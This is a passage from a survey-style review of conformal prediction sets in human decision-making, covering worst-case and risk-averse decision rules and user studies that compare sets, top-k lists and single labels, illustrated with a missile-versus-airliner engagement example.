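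### The case for the worst-case rule

Kiyani and colleagues defend the worst-case rule for a different kind of decision-maker, one who wants a good result with high probability and will accept a lower average to get it. Their measure is value at risk, which they define in terms of utility, the benefit from an outcome. In terms of losses, it is the smallest limit that an action's loss stays within with probability at least $1 - \alpha$:

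$$\ell_\alpha(a) = \min\{\ell : \mathbb{P}(L(a, Y) \le \ell) \ge 1 - \alpha\}$$

Here $L(a, Y)$ is the loss from action $a$ when the true class is $Y$. A person who is risk-averse in this sense picks the action with the lowest limit.

The first of the two results they prove is about a person whose only information about the true class is a prediction set with marginal coverage of at least $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is below 0.5. Many data distributions are compatible with that coverage, and the worst-case rule is the best choice if the actual distribution is the least favourable of them.

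The second, more surprising result is that even someone who knew the full probabilities would do just as well working from a suitably designed set. Simeone gives a short proof for a single input. For any action and its limit, the classes for which the action's loss is within the limit have, by definition, a combined probability of at least $1 - \alpha$. They therefore form a valid prediction set, and the worst loss inside it is no higher than the limit. No valid set gives that action a lower worst-case loss, so searching over all valid sets with the worst-case rule must find the same action as searching with the full probabilities.

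The best set for this purpose contains the classes for which the chosen action is good enough, so it depends on the losses as well as on the classifier. A single cut-off on softmax scores would usually produce a different set. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, risk-averse calibration, needs the losses before it can build any sets, and Kiyani and colleagues leave open what happens if those losses are wrong. The algorithm also computes an action for each set, which raises the question of why a crew should see the set and not just the recommended action.

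The choice of $\alpha$ can also decide whether the crew fires. With the original losses, a missile probability of 0.9 and a guarantee that applies to each track separately, setting $\alpha = 0.05$ gives limits of 100 for engaging, 50 for holding and 10 for querying. The best action is to query, and the set contains both classes. With $\alpha = 0.1$, engaging has a loss of 0 with probability 0.9, which is just enough to make its limit 0. The best set is now {missile}, and the crew should fire even if it has time to query. Under the expected-loss rule, it should query. Value at risk ignores how bad the worst 10% of outcomes are, so it leaves out the one-in-ten chance of shooting down an airliner.

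Kiyani and colleagues tested their method on chest X-rays from patients who were healthy or had pneumonia, COVID-19 or another lung problem. A program chose among no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further tests. Acting on calibrated probabilities gave the highest average utility, but it left more than 60% of the COVID-19 patients with no action. Risk-averse calibration with $\alpha = 0.02$ reduced that share to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%.

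The strength of this argument against the expected-loss rule depends on the utilities the researchers chose. They gave 10 points for leaving a healthy patient alone and 4 for testing one, and 0 for leaving a COVID-19 patient alone and 8 for testing one. For a patient who either is healthy or has COVID-19, doing nothing then has a higher expected utility than testing whenever the probability of COVID-19 is below 43%. Someone who finds that unacceptable could argue that a missed case should have a lower utility. If the loss from a missed case were ten times as large, the threshold would fall to about 6%.

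That reply assumes that people can put numbers on such losses and that the probabilities are calibrated for every class. Risk-averse calibration also needs numerical losses, but its coverage guarantee doesn't depend on calibrated probabilities.

### Losses outside the set

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, go back to expected loss and ask what someone should do who has only a set. They imagine an opponent who may choose any probabilities for the classes, provided that the set $S$ keeps a probability of at least $1 - \alpha$. The worst expected loss that the opponent can inflict on action $a$ is

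$$L_S(a; \alpha) = \ell_{\text{in}}(a) + \alpha \cdot \max\bigl(\ell_{\text{out}}(a) - \ell_{\text{in}}(a),\, 0\bigr)$$

where $\ell_{\text{in}}(a)$ is the action's largest loss for any class inside the set and $\ell_{\text{out}}(a)$ is its largest loss for any class outside it. The best action is the one with the lowest total. If the worst class is already in the set, the second term is zero and the formula reduces to the worst-case rule.

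The formula matters most for short sets. Suppose the set is {missile}, the only other possible class is airliner, and $\alpha = 0.05$. Under the ordinary worst-case rule, only the missile counts, so the crew should engage however terrible it would be to shoot down an airliner. Wang and Dobriban's formula gives engaging a loss of 0.05 × 100, or 5, against 10 for querying and 50 for holding, so engaging is still best. But if the loss from shooting down an airliner were more than 200, the crew should query, and if it were more than 1,000, a crew without time to query should hold.

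Wang and Dobriban's derivation assumes coverage of at least $1 - \alpha$ for each individual input, but conformal sets generally guarantee only marginal coverage, which is an average over inputs. On a hard track, the chance that a set containing only "missile" is wrong could be far above 5%, so the penalty for the missing airliner would be too small. They acknowledge this gap and rely on experiments to show that the rule still helps.

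They repeated the X-ray test with losses in place of utilities. With the original values, their method made fewer critical mistakes than risk-averse calibration, at a slightly higher average loss. They then multiplied the losses from serious errors by ten. As $\alpha$ grew, the average loss under risk-averse calibration rose sharply, while the loss under their method stayed stable and came close to the result from calibrated probabilities. This is what one would expect if the worst-case rule doesn't account for rare disasters outside the set.

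### Guarantees for each action

A guarantee that averages over all decisions can also hold when the failures are concentrated in one type of decision. If a crew holds fire on 900 of 1,000 tracks and engages the other 100, a guarantee that losses stay within the promised limits on 95% of tracks allows 50 exceptions. All 50 could be engagements, so half of the crew's decisions to fire could turn out worse than promised.

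In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) require the coverage to hold separately for each action that the worst-case rule recommends. No more than about 5 of the 100 engagements could then be exceptions. This is harder to achieve than separate coverage for each class, because changing the sets changes the recommended actions, and therefore which cases the designer has to measure coverage over for each action.

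Their theory covers a finite list of separate actions, which fits engage, hold and query, but it is weaker than the earlier result for marginal coverage. The best sets under the new requirement always produce a policy that meets the safety condition for each action, but a better policy may exist that no such sets would produce. Zhu and colleagues describe a specialised action that is excellent for a few easy inputs and poor elsewhere. An unrestricted policy could use it on exactly those inputs, whereas the set-based method may fall back on a safe default near the boundary. Engagements are also rare, so a designer may have few calibration cases that lead to one.

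All of these methods assume that the true class stays the same whatever the crew does. This is reasonable for the identity of a track but not for its behaviour. For example, an aircraft may turn away after a radio warning but continue if nobody calls it. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, handle such cases with a separate set of possible outcomes for each action. The decision-maker compares the worst outcome in each set and takes the action whose worst outcome is best.

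Even if each action's set is right 95% of the time, the set for the selected action may be right less often. A set that wrongly leaves out a disaster makes its action look attractive, so the rule tends to select actions whose sets are wrong. With three actions, the selected action's set could miss the actual outcome up to 15% of the time. Zheng and Jin therefore require 95% coverage of the outcome that follows from the selected action. They tested their procedure in simulations and on an email-marketing experiment. A company can try each action on many customers and record what happens, but a navy has no comparable record of what follows when its ships open fire.

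### What the operator knows and the classifier doesn't

So far, the person has known only what the display shows. If that were always true, there would be little reason to have a person choose the action, because once people had agreed on the losses, a program could compare the expected losses faster than a crew and without arithmetic mistakes. Hullman and colleagues also consider people who have private information that the model did not use. Such information is the main argument for keeping human judgment in the decision.

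Suppose the display gives a calibrated missile probability of 0.9, and the operator has just overheard a pilot giving air traffic control a position that matches the track. Suppose also that operators overhear such a message for 60% of airliners and, through coincidence or deception, for 1% of missiles. Bayes' rule combines this with the display:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{missile} \mid \text{message}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.60} \approx 0.13$$

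The expected loss is now about 87 for engaging, 6.5 for holding fire and 3 for querying. A crew with no time to query should hold fire, even though the display alone would have led it to engage.

Weaker evidence could also change the decision. A flight schedule might show an airliner due in the area about now. If such a match is ten times as likely when the object is an airliner as when it is a missile, the missile probability falls from 0.9 to 0.47, and holding is again better than engaging. When the missile probability starts at 0.9, any evidence more than 4.5 times as likely from an airliner as from a missile is enough to make holding the better choice.

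A set can work well with private information. The classifier narrows the options to missile and airliner, and the overheard message distinguishes between them. But the set doesn't show how strong the message needs to be. The crew might see the same two-class set if the missile probability were 0.99, and the message would then have to be about 50 times as likely if the object were an airliner as if it were a missile to justify holding fire. If the set were {missile}, an operator who treated it as the full list of options would have to disregard the message.

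The benefit depends on whether the information is related to what the track is. With no time to query, a crew that always follows the 0.9 display has an expected loss of 10 per track. If it also listens for pilots' messages and holds fire when it hears one, the expected loss falls to 4.45. An operator who hears nothing useful but holds fire on a fifth of the tracks because of hunches unrelated to what the tracks are would also say they were using their judgment, but the expected loss rises to 17.

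An operator can also count the same evidence twice. This happens if the classifier has already used the track's altitude and speed, and the operator then lowers the missile probability because the track is climbing. The Bayes' rule calculation above assumes that, for a given type of object, the message is unrelated to whatever produced the classifier's score. An operator needs to know what goes into the classifier to judge whether that is true. Engineers could also feed flight schedules into the classifier, in which case the schedule would no longer be a reason for an operator to overrule it.

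*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that uses the person's information to build the set. The person proposes a set, and the machine then revises it. The machine should rarely remove the true answer if the person included it, and should often add it if the person left it out.

For a single exchange, the smallest sets that meet both requirements use one cut-off for classes the person proposed and another for the rest. An operator who has overheard the pilot might propose {airliner}. If the classifier gives airliner 0.10 and missile 0.90, a single cut-off of 0.15 for all classes would leave only {missile}. Lowering the cut-off to 0.05 for the classes she proposed would make the final set {missile, airliner}.

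Suppose operators' sets contain the true label for 80 of 100 tracks. If the machine removes the true label from at most 5% of those 80 sets and adds it to at least 70% of the other 20, the final sets contain it for at least 76 + 14 = 90 tracks. This guarantee covers the sets, not the operator's final choice, so the crew still needs a rule for acting on them.

Noorani and colleagues extend this to conversations in which the person and the machine revise their sets several times. The machine's answers may influence what the person proposes next, so the method doesn't rely on exchangeability or on any model of human behaviour. The algorithm adjusts its cut-offs after each case, once the true answer is known. In a hospital, test results often provide that answer, but a crew that holds fire on a track may never find out what it was.

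## Experiments comparing prediction sets with ranked lists and single labels

The decision rules in the previous section assume a person who can weigh losses and update probabilities, but people may trust a set too much or pick the wrong member of it. Since 2022, researchers have studied this by giving people sets, lists or single labels and counting their correct answers. All participants in the trials below were paid volunteers from Prolific, a website that supplies participants for online studies. The displays were lenient, meaning that people could also give an answer that wasn't shown.

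### Higher trust, equal accuracy

In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) showed 18 photographs from CIFAR-100 to two groups of 15 people. One group saw the classifier's top label beside each photograph, and the other saw a RAPS set with a coverage target of 90%. Participants named the object and gave ratings from 1 to 10. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of display had no effect.

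| Measure | Single label | Prediction set | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 76% | 0.999 |
| Usefulness of the display | 5.43 | 6.94 | 0.003 |
| Confidence in own answer | 7.21 | 7.88 | 0.082 |
| Trust in the classifier | 5.87 | 8.00 | below 0.001 |

People with sets trusted the classifier much more but were no more accurate. On the easiest third of the photographs, they were also more confident in their answers (8.82 against 7.88), while their accuracy was 87% against 90%. Chance could easily explain that gap in accuracy, but nothing suggests that the extra confidence was justified.

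The trial was too small to show that sets don't help. With 15 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy only if it was about as large as the standard deviation between people. A larger trial later found differences around half that size. The photographs were also unrepresentative. Babbar and colleagues picked six on which the top label was wrong but the set contained the true class. On the rest, both displays contained the true class, so nobody saw a wrong set. Cresswell and colleagues object that hand-picking images breaks the exchangeability between calibration and test cases, which invalidates the coverage guarantee. But accuracy was equal even though the selection should have favoured the sets.

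Babbar and colleagues nevertheless claim in their abstract that sets improve performance over a single label, and *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites their work as evidence that sets can raise human accuracy. The improvement they measured came from a second experiment, which compared two kinds of set. Half of its 60 participants saw ordinary RAPS sets for 15 photographs. The other half used a method that shows smaller sets for some photographs and leaves the rest to the person. This second group was right on 76% of the photographs, against 67% for the group with ordinary sets (p = 0.002).

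The second experiment also gave clear evidence that people relied too much on the sets. On three of the 15 photographs, the ordinary set did not contain the true class. For example, a picture of a forest came with the set "willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile, lizard" and a statement that the classifier was 90% sure the answer was among them. On these three photographs, people chose a wrong answer from the set 93% of the time, so they were right at most 7% of the time. The other group saw a message that the classifier was unsure and had no suggestions. The averages in Babbar and colleagues' paper imply that this group was right about 28% of the time on the same photographs.

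### Sets against lists of three

Cresswell and colleagues ran a larger trial in 2024, using random cases instead of hand-picked ones. They recruited 450 people for three tasks. In the first, people identified 20 kinds of everyday object in photographs taken from awkward angles. In the second, they read Reddit comments and chose among ten categories, such as gratitude, annoyance and curiosity. In the third, they read a sentence from Wikipedia with one name highlighted and chose among 20 types, such as athlete, company and political party.

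For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 had a top-3 list and 50 had a conformal set. All the possible classes stayed on the screen. People with a list or a set also saw its coverage rate, for example "92%", but no scores and no indication of which class the classifier ranked highest. After 20 practice cases, participants classified 100 photographs or 50 texts and saw the correct answer after each response. They could therefore learn how far to trust the list or set, but a crew would rarely get such prompt feedback.

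The researchers matched the coverage of the sets to that of the lists on calibration data, but the match was not exact on new cases. In the emotion task, the lists contained the true class 94.4% of the time and the sets 91.8%, which gave the lists a slight advantage.

The table below gives the differences in accuracy as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation between people.

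| Task | Average set size | Top-3 over no aid | Sets over no aid | Sets over top-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.82 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Sets beat top-3 lists on all three tasks, with p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008. Every difference in the table was statistically significant except the 0.3 for top-3 lists over no aid on objects. Cresswell and colleagues used one-sided tests, so they assumed in advance which display would do better. The advantage of sets over lists would remain significant on every task if the p-values were doubled to remove that assumption.

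These effects are moderate. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means a random person shown sets would outscore a random person shown top-3 lists about 64% of the time. In the emotion task, average accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with lists.

People with sets answered reliably faster than both other groups only in the name task (d = 0.9 in each comparison). In the object task, they had the lowest average response time, and in the emotion task, people without any aid were fastest, but these differences could be due to chance. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that reading a set takes effort, which can cancel the time saved by a shortlist.

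The object photographs appeared for only 0.22 seconds, which made the objects harder to recognise, but there was still no deadline for answering.

#### Choosing from the set

People picked a label from the prediction set about as often as the coverage rate on the screen. These adoption rates were 95%, 92% and 99% when the stated coverage was 94%, 92% and 98%, respectively. For top-3 lists, the adoption rates were 97%, 94% and 99%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that sets of varying length may show people more clearly when to trust the classifier. But the top-3 lists were also longer on average, which would raise adoption anyway. The overall match between adoption and stated coverage also doesn't show that people chose a label outside the set when the set lacked the correct one.

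Most errors in the emotion task came from people picking the wrong class from a set that contained the right one. People chose from the set 92% of the time but were right only 59.1% of the time, so at least 33% of all answers were wrong choices from a set. Only about 8% of the sets lacked the true class, so at least a quarter of all answers were wrong choices from sets that contained it. These make up at least about 60% of the errors, and higher coverage would not have prevented them.

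Prediction sets improved participants' accuracy most when they contained only one label. Cresswell and colleagues did not plan this analysis and ran no significance tests on it, but the pattern appeared in all three tasks. People without aid also did best on the cases that produced single-label sets, so the same cases tended to be hard for both the classifier and the participants.

The trial shows that prediction sets are better than top-3 lists, but it had no single-label arm, so it can't show whether sets are better than one label. When the set contained only one class, a single-label display would have shown the same class, and might have given people most of the same benefit over a top-3 list, which always included two wrong classes. But a person who sees one label every time can't tell which cases are doubtful, and might trust the label too little on easy cases or too much on doubtful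 ones.

#### Longer sets and weaker classifiers

In a follow-up with another 150 people, Cresswell and colleagues changed the sets and the classifier. They first adjusted RAPS for the emotion task so that the average set grew from 2.49 classes to 2.77, with the same classifier and coverage target. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, not far above the 55.4% for top-3 lists. This drop is small relative to the standard errors of 1.2 and 1.3 points, so it is at most weak evidence that the change reduced accuracy. People were about equally accurate under both settings when given sets of the same size, but the new setting produced fewer sets with only one class.

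The researchers also replaced the object classifier, which was 83.3% accurate, with one that was 61.1% accurate. People given conformal sets did much better with the stronger classifier, but the difference was smaller for people given top-3 lists. A conformal set can shrink to one class as the classifier improves, while a top-3 list always contains at least two wrong classes.

#### The classifier on its own

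In two of the three tasks, the classifier alone was more accurate than people who saw its prediction sets. The classifier's top label was right 67.2% of the time on emotions and 91.1% on names. On emotions, people making the final choice got about eight fewer answers right per hundred than the classifier did. Both of those classifiers were trained on examples from the same collection as the test cases, so they may have learned patterns in how the collection was labelled that a newcomer couldn't know. The object classifier had no such training, and people were more accurate than it even without help.

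A prediction set can lower people's accuracy on particular classes even when it raises their average. In the object task, people with sets sometimes did better than either the classifier or unaided people on classes such as backpacks, books and candles. They tended to do worse than unaided people on bandages, batteries and mobile phones, where the classifier was poor.

### A thousand possible labels

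Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, asked 600 people to label 16 ImageNet photographs each, choosing among a thousand classes. One group had no aid, and the others saw the classifier's top label, a top-10 list or a RAPS set with a coverage target of 95%. Anyone who wanted a different answer could search the labels by keyword or browse a tree of categories. Each correct label earned 25 cents on top of a fixed payment of $4.

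The single label and the top-10 list came with softmax scores. The sets listed the likeliest classes first but had no scores.

Four of each person's 16 photographs were ordinary. The other 12 were out-of-distribution, meaning that they differed in kind from the images used to train and calibrate the classifier. The researchers made these 12 by adding severe blur, snow or frost to ordinary ImageNet photographs. They balanced both groups between photographs that were easy and hard for the classifier, and between shorter and longer prediction sets.

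Average accuracy was 41% with no aid, 63% with a single label, 64% with a top-10 list and 66% with a set. Accuracy with each of the three displays varied widely by type of photograph. The numbers in brackets in the table below show how often each display contained the true class.

| Photographs | Average set size | Single label | Top-10 list | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8.0 | 55.6% (40%) | 64.5% (100%) | 74.2% (90%) |
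| Corrupted, easy | 5.0 or 28.1 | 89.6% (100%) | 85.7% (100%) | 79.5% (100%) |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30.1 | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 90.8 | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

In the second row, the sets averaged 5.0 classes for half of the photographs and 28.1 for the other half. Every display in that row contained the true class for every photograph. People did best with the single label, which they could have copied each time to score 100%, while the sets usually also included several wrong classes. People also did worse with sets than with the other displays on ordinary easy photographs.

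In the first row, people shown sets did clearly better than people shown single labels. They also appear to have done better than people shown top-10 lists, but the uncertainty intervals overlap. For ordinary hard photographs, the sets were longer, averaging 51.5 classes, and accuracy with sets was only 52.8%.

The clearest advantage for sets is in the third row. The single label was wrong for all ten of these photographs, and people who saw it were right 16.9% of the time, compared with 23.6% for people without any aid. The sets contained the true class for nine of the ten, and people who saw them were right almost twice as often as people without aid.

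In the last row, people with prediction sets were right 51.1% of the time, and people with no aid 52.2%. The sets contained about 91 classes and nearly always included the true one, but they gave no measurable benefit. The top-10 list lowered accuracy by 22 points compared with no aid. It contained the true class for only two in ten photographs.

Zhang and colleagues could not explain why unaided people did so much better on the photographs in the last row than on those in the third. Each row covers only ten photographs, so a few that people could easily recognise would be enough to produce the difference. The difference does show that people do not always struggle with photographs that have long prediction sets. The length of a set reflects how hard the photograph is for the classifier, and snow or blur may make a photograph harder for a classifier than for a person.

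As in the emotion task, people often overlooked the right answer when it was on the screen. When they mislabeled ordinary hard photographs, the true class had been in the prediction set 60% of the time and in the top-10 list 80% of the time.

#### How wrong, and how much people would pay

Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each answer was from the correct label by counting the steps between them in the tree of categories. This partly addresses the earlier objection that accuracy counts every error the same. On ordinary hard photographs with shorter sets, people's answers averaged 1.48 steps from the correct label with sets, about 1.8 with either a single label or a top-10 list, and 2.44 with no aid. On corrupted hard photographs, people with sets averaged 3.4 steps when the sets were longer and 4.2 when they were shorter. A long set may therefore give useful clues even to people who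 choose the wrong label from it.

This distance measures how similar two labels are in meaning, not how harmful it would be to confuse them. An airliner might be close to a military transport in a tree of aircraft types, but confusing the two could still be disastrous.

At the end, participants stated how much they would pay, between $0 and $8, to use the same display for another 16 photographs. The averages were $1.84 for the top-10 list, $1.78 for sets and $1.70 for the single label. The displays had increased earnings by about $0.88, $0.98 and $0.86 respectively, so people overvalued all three, and they did not value sets above the others. By contrast, Babbar and colleagues found much higher ratings for trust and usefulness, which suggests that such ratings depend heavily on the task or on how researchers ask the question.

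When participants described their strategies, 39% of those with sets said they looked at the classifier's suggestions first and then checked them against their own judgment. Another 23% said they formed their own view first and then looked for it in the set, which is one of the strategies Hullman and colleagues consider. Few people ignored the suggestions entirely. On the 12 corrupted photographs, 48% of people with sets always chose a suggested label, compared with 25% of those with top-10 lists and 3% of those with a single label.

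#### Coverage on the corrupted photographs

The sets' success on hard corrupted photographs depended on high coverage. Sets for the photographs in the trial contained the true class 90% of the time, which was unusually high. Across all the photographs that the researchers corrupted in the same five ways, coverage ranged from 72% for one type of blur to 91% for another.

Those rates include both easy and hard photographs. The researchers called a photograph easy if the classifier gave its true class a fairly high score, so most of the missing labels must have come from hard photographs. Coverage for typical hard photographs with the worst kinds of corruption would therefore have been below 72%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether large sets would still help if coverage fell. People with top-10 lists had low accuracy in the last row of the table, which suggests that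 long displays can do harm when they usually omit the true class.

### Why the two large trials differ

Cresswell and colleagues found a consistent advantage for sets, while Zhang and colleagues found an advantage on some photographs and a disadvantage on others. The two trials differed in several ways.

| | Cresswell and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible classes | 10 or 20 | 1,000 |
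| Average set size | 1.68 to 2.49 | 2.6 to 90.8, depending on the type of photograph |
| Other displays | Top-3 list | Single label and top-10 list |
| Scores | None | With single labels and top-10 lists, but not with sets |
| Coverage of the displays | Nearly equal | Very different on hard photographs |
| Test cases | Similar to calibration cases | Three-quarters corrupted |

The results are easier to reconcile when the displays have equal coverage. In both trials, people then found the right answer more often when the display contained fewer wrong ones. Cresswell and colleagues compared sets of about two classes with lists of three, and people did better with the sets. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, all the displays had 100% coverage on the easy corrupted photographs, and people did best with one class, next best with ten, and worst with sets that averaged about 17.

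Sets were shorter in one trial and often longer in the other, largely because the number of classes differed. A set can't have more than ten members when there are only ten emotions, but an uncertain classifier with a thousand classes needs dozens to reach 95% coverage. Having many classes also makes the task harder for people without aid, since they have to find the correct label as well as recognise the object. Single labels save people that search, which may explain some of their 22-point advantage over no aid.

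On hard corrupted photographs, people did better with 30 classes than with ten or one. Length can't explain this result, but the displays also had very different coverage. A top-10 list with 60% coverage lacked the right answer more often than a set with 90% coverage. A fixed list of 30 classes might have worked as well as the sets, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one. Their trial therefore shows that having the true class on the screen helped, but not that varying the length of the sets did.

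Neither trial included sets with scores, so the effect of the scores cannot be separated from the effect of the set. On easy photographs, people may have chosen the right label because it had a high score, such as 0.95, beside it, while people with sets had only the order of the classes to guide them. Some participants with single labels or top-10 lists did report relying on high scores. Sets with scores might have done better on easy photographs. On corrupted photographs, the scores could have misled people, because temperature scaling and similar corrections often fail on such images.

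The advantage of prediction sets also depends on what they are compared with. Cresswell and colleagues found an advantage over top-3 lists, which showed people two wrong classes even on the easiest cases. Zhang and colleagues found an overall advantage of only three percentage points over a single label with a score, and this depended on the mix of photographs. On ordinary photographs, accuracy was 76% with top-10 lists, 74% with single labels and 73% with sets. On corrupted photographs, which made up 75% of the trial, it was 59%, 59% and 63%. With these rounded figures, sets would have a higher average accuracy than single labels only if more than about 20% of the photographs were corrupted, and a higher average than top-10 lists only if more than about 43% were.

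Hullman and colleagues warn against using any single experiment to decide which coverage level or algorithm works best for people in general. The sensitivity to the mix of photographs supports that warning. Cresswell and colleagues' tasks are closer in number of options to a display with four classes of aircraft. A system that distinguishes hundreds of vehicle types in smoke or bad weather would have more in common with Zhang and colleagues' task.

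### Unequal benefits

Cresswell and colleagues' first trial showed that sets could help on average and still do harm on some classes. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) then tested whether sets help equally across groups of cases. They recruited 600 people for three new tasks: naming the occupation of a person in a photograph, naming the occupation of the subject of a short biography, and recognising the emotion in an actor's voice. They grouped the photographs by the person's age, and the biographies and recordings by the person's gender.

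For each task, 50 people had no aid and 50 had ordinary conformal sets with 90% marginal coverage. Another 50 had sets with a separate threshold for each group, which gave every group nearly the same coverage. The last 50 had sets from a method that fixes the average number of classes per set, which the researchers chose to also give about 90% coverage. The experiment did not test single labels or fixed-length lists.

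The researchers report the benefit of each display as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a correct answer with sets divided by the odds without them. If people are right 60% of the time unaided (odds of 1.5), an odds ratio of 1.37 would raise their accuracy to about 67%, and a ratio of 0.91 would lower it to about 58%.

| Age of the person in the photograph | One threshold for everyone | Separate threshold for each group |
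|---|---|---|
| Younger | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Middle | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Older | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 |

With one threshold, people improved most on photographs of younger people, the group on which the classifier was most accurate. Separate thresholds made the benefits less equal. They reduced the largest gap in coverage between groups from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6, but increased the largest gap in average set size from 0.75 classes to 3.16. On groups where the classifier was less accurate, it could reach 90% coverage only by listing more classes, and the longer sets helped people less.

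The pattern was similar in the other tasks. The researchers divided the odds ratio of the group that benefited most by that of the group that benefited least. Separate thresholds raised this ratio from 1.26 to 1.51 for photographs, from 1.12 to 1.33 for biographies, and from 1.01 to 1.28 for voices. Across the experiments, unequal benefits were associated with differences in set size and in the share of sets with only one label, but not with differences in coverage.

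The evidence for harm is weak. Neither of the odds ratios of 0.91 was statistically significant, and the researchers did not report significance tests for the comparison between the two kinds of threshold. If neither kind were fairer, separate thresholds would still do worse on all three tasks one time in eight. The link with set size makes the result more believable because it agrees with the two earlier trials.

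Cresswell and colleagues recommend that designers aim for equal set sizes or equal shares of singletons across groups instead of equal coverage. Sets for the harder groups would then omit the true class more often. That may be acceptable if all mistakes are equally serious, which is how their accuracy measure counts them, but it is less acceptable if the harder group is airliners and the missing label is "airliner".

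Their groups also differed from the classes that people had to name, whereas the separate thresholds for airliners and fighters described earlier apply to the classes themselves. Ding and colleagues studied thresholds for individual classes in 2025 with simulated people. A simulated expert always recognises the true class if it is in the set, so accuracy equals coverage. A simulated guesser picks a member of the set at random, so long sets are almost useless. Separate thresholds for each plant species produced very long sets and worked well only when the simulated person behaved mostly like the expert. A single threshold and the PAS method performed well across the whole range from guesser to expert.

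The participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial performed between those extremes. On the hard corrupted photographs, with sets of about 30 classes, they were right 45% of the time, while the simulated expert would have been right 90% of the time and the random guesser about 3%. Participants could also answer outside the set, which neither simulated person can do.

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) also relies on simulated choices. It compares conformal sets with top-k lists by using a mathematical model to predict what people would choose from each, based on how often they confuse different kinds of object in photographs. Simulation makes it easy to test many designs, but the predictions depend on the assumptions built into the model about how people use a set. A model based only on which objects people confuse would not predict that they choose "willow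 tree" for a forest because a classifier gives that label 90% confidence.

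## Experiments that make people choose from the set

All the displays in the previous section were lenient, meaning that people could answer outside the set. When a set lacked the true class, people had to notice this and answer outside it to be correct, but in Babbar and colleagues' experiment they hardly ever did. A strict display accepts only answers from the set. Since 2023, a group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany has argued that this restriction can make people more accurate.

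The group argues that a lenient display works well only if people know when to distrust it, and studies have not found a reliable way to teach them. With a strict display, people don't have to make that judgment. If the set contains the true class, they have fewer wrong answers to choose from. Their answer is certain to be wrong if the set omits the true class, but the designer controls how often this happens by choosing $\alpha$. Lowering $\alpha$ reduces omissions but makes the sets longer and harder to choose from. The designer can therefore look for the value that produces the most correct answers.

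If every set contains only the classifier's top class, the person just confirms it, and if every set contains every class, the person works unaided. The group expects accuracy to be highest between these extremes. Even there, a strict display leaves the person nothing to decide when the set contains only one class, as it did on the easy track.

### Strict against lenient

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this on 2,751 people from Prolific in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023, published at a conference in 2024). Participants chose among 16 labels, such as airplane, truck, bear and clock, to name the object in photographs distorted enough that people sometimes get them wrong. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the classifier.

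Each of the 1,200 photographs appeared with 16 different sets, from the classifier's top label alone to all 16 labels. Participants gave 194,407 answers, about ten for each of the 19,200 pairs of photograph and set. The researchers could then calculate people's accuracy for any $\alpha$ by looking up the answers for the sets that $\alpha$ would have produced.

The strict version offered only the labels in the set. The lenient version encouraged people to choose from the set but included an "Other" option that let them pick any remaining label. If a set was empty, both versions allowed any answer.

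People were more accurate with the strict version at every value of $\alpha$ that gave competitive results. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez plot the two accuracy curves but don't state the size of the advantage. At high values of $\alpha$, the curves meet at the accuracy of unaided people because most of the sets are empty.

To explain the result, the researchers compared how many people in the lenient version answered correctly when the set omitted the right label with how many answered incorrectly when the set contained it. The second group was consistently larger. But this comparison doesn't fully explain the result, because some people in that group must have picked a wrong label from inside the set, which they could also do with a strict display.

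Suppose that 95 of 100 sets contain the true label, and that people with the lenient version, which allows answers outside the set, are right on 85 of those 95 and on 2 of the other 5. If nine of their ten errors on the 95 sets were wrong choices from inside the set, barring outside answers would correct at most one error and lose two right answers, so the strict version would do worse. In the study, the strict version did better. Assuming that both groups were equally able, the option to answer outside the set must have made people lose more right answers on sets that contained the true label than they gained on sets that didn't.

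The group has since extended the strict design from labels to actions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a forest fire, putting out one burning tile at a time. A trained program scored the tiles, and players could choose only tiles that scored close to the best one. The reward was based on how many tiles caught fire. At the best setting, players' average reward was 29.65% better than that of players with a free choice, and 2.31% better than the program's.

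The advantage over the program was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the researchers appear to have picked the best of dozens of settings using the same games, which tends to overstate an advantage. All the restricted versions barred the other tiles, so the game can't show whether players would have done worse with advice they were free to ignore.

### Are shorter sets always easier?

The strict design relies on people finding shorter sets easier to choose from, as long as the sets contain the true class. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call this monotonicity and define a weaker and a stronger form.

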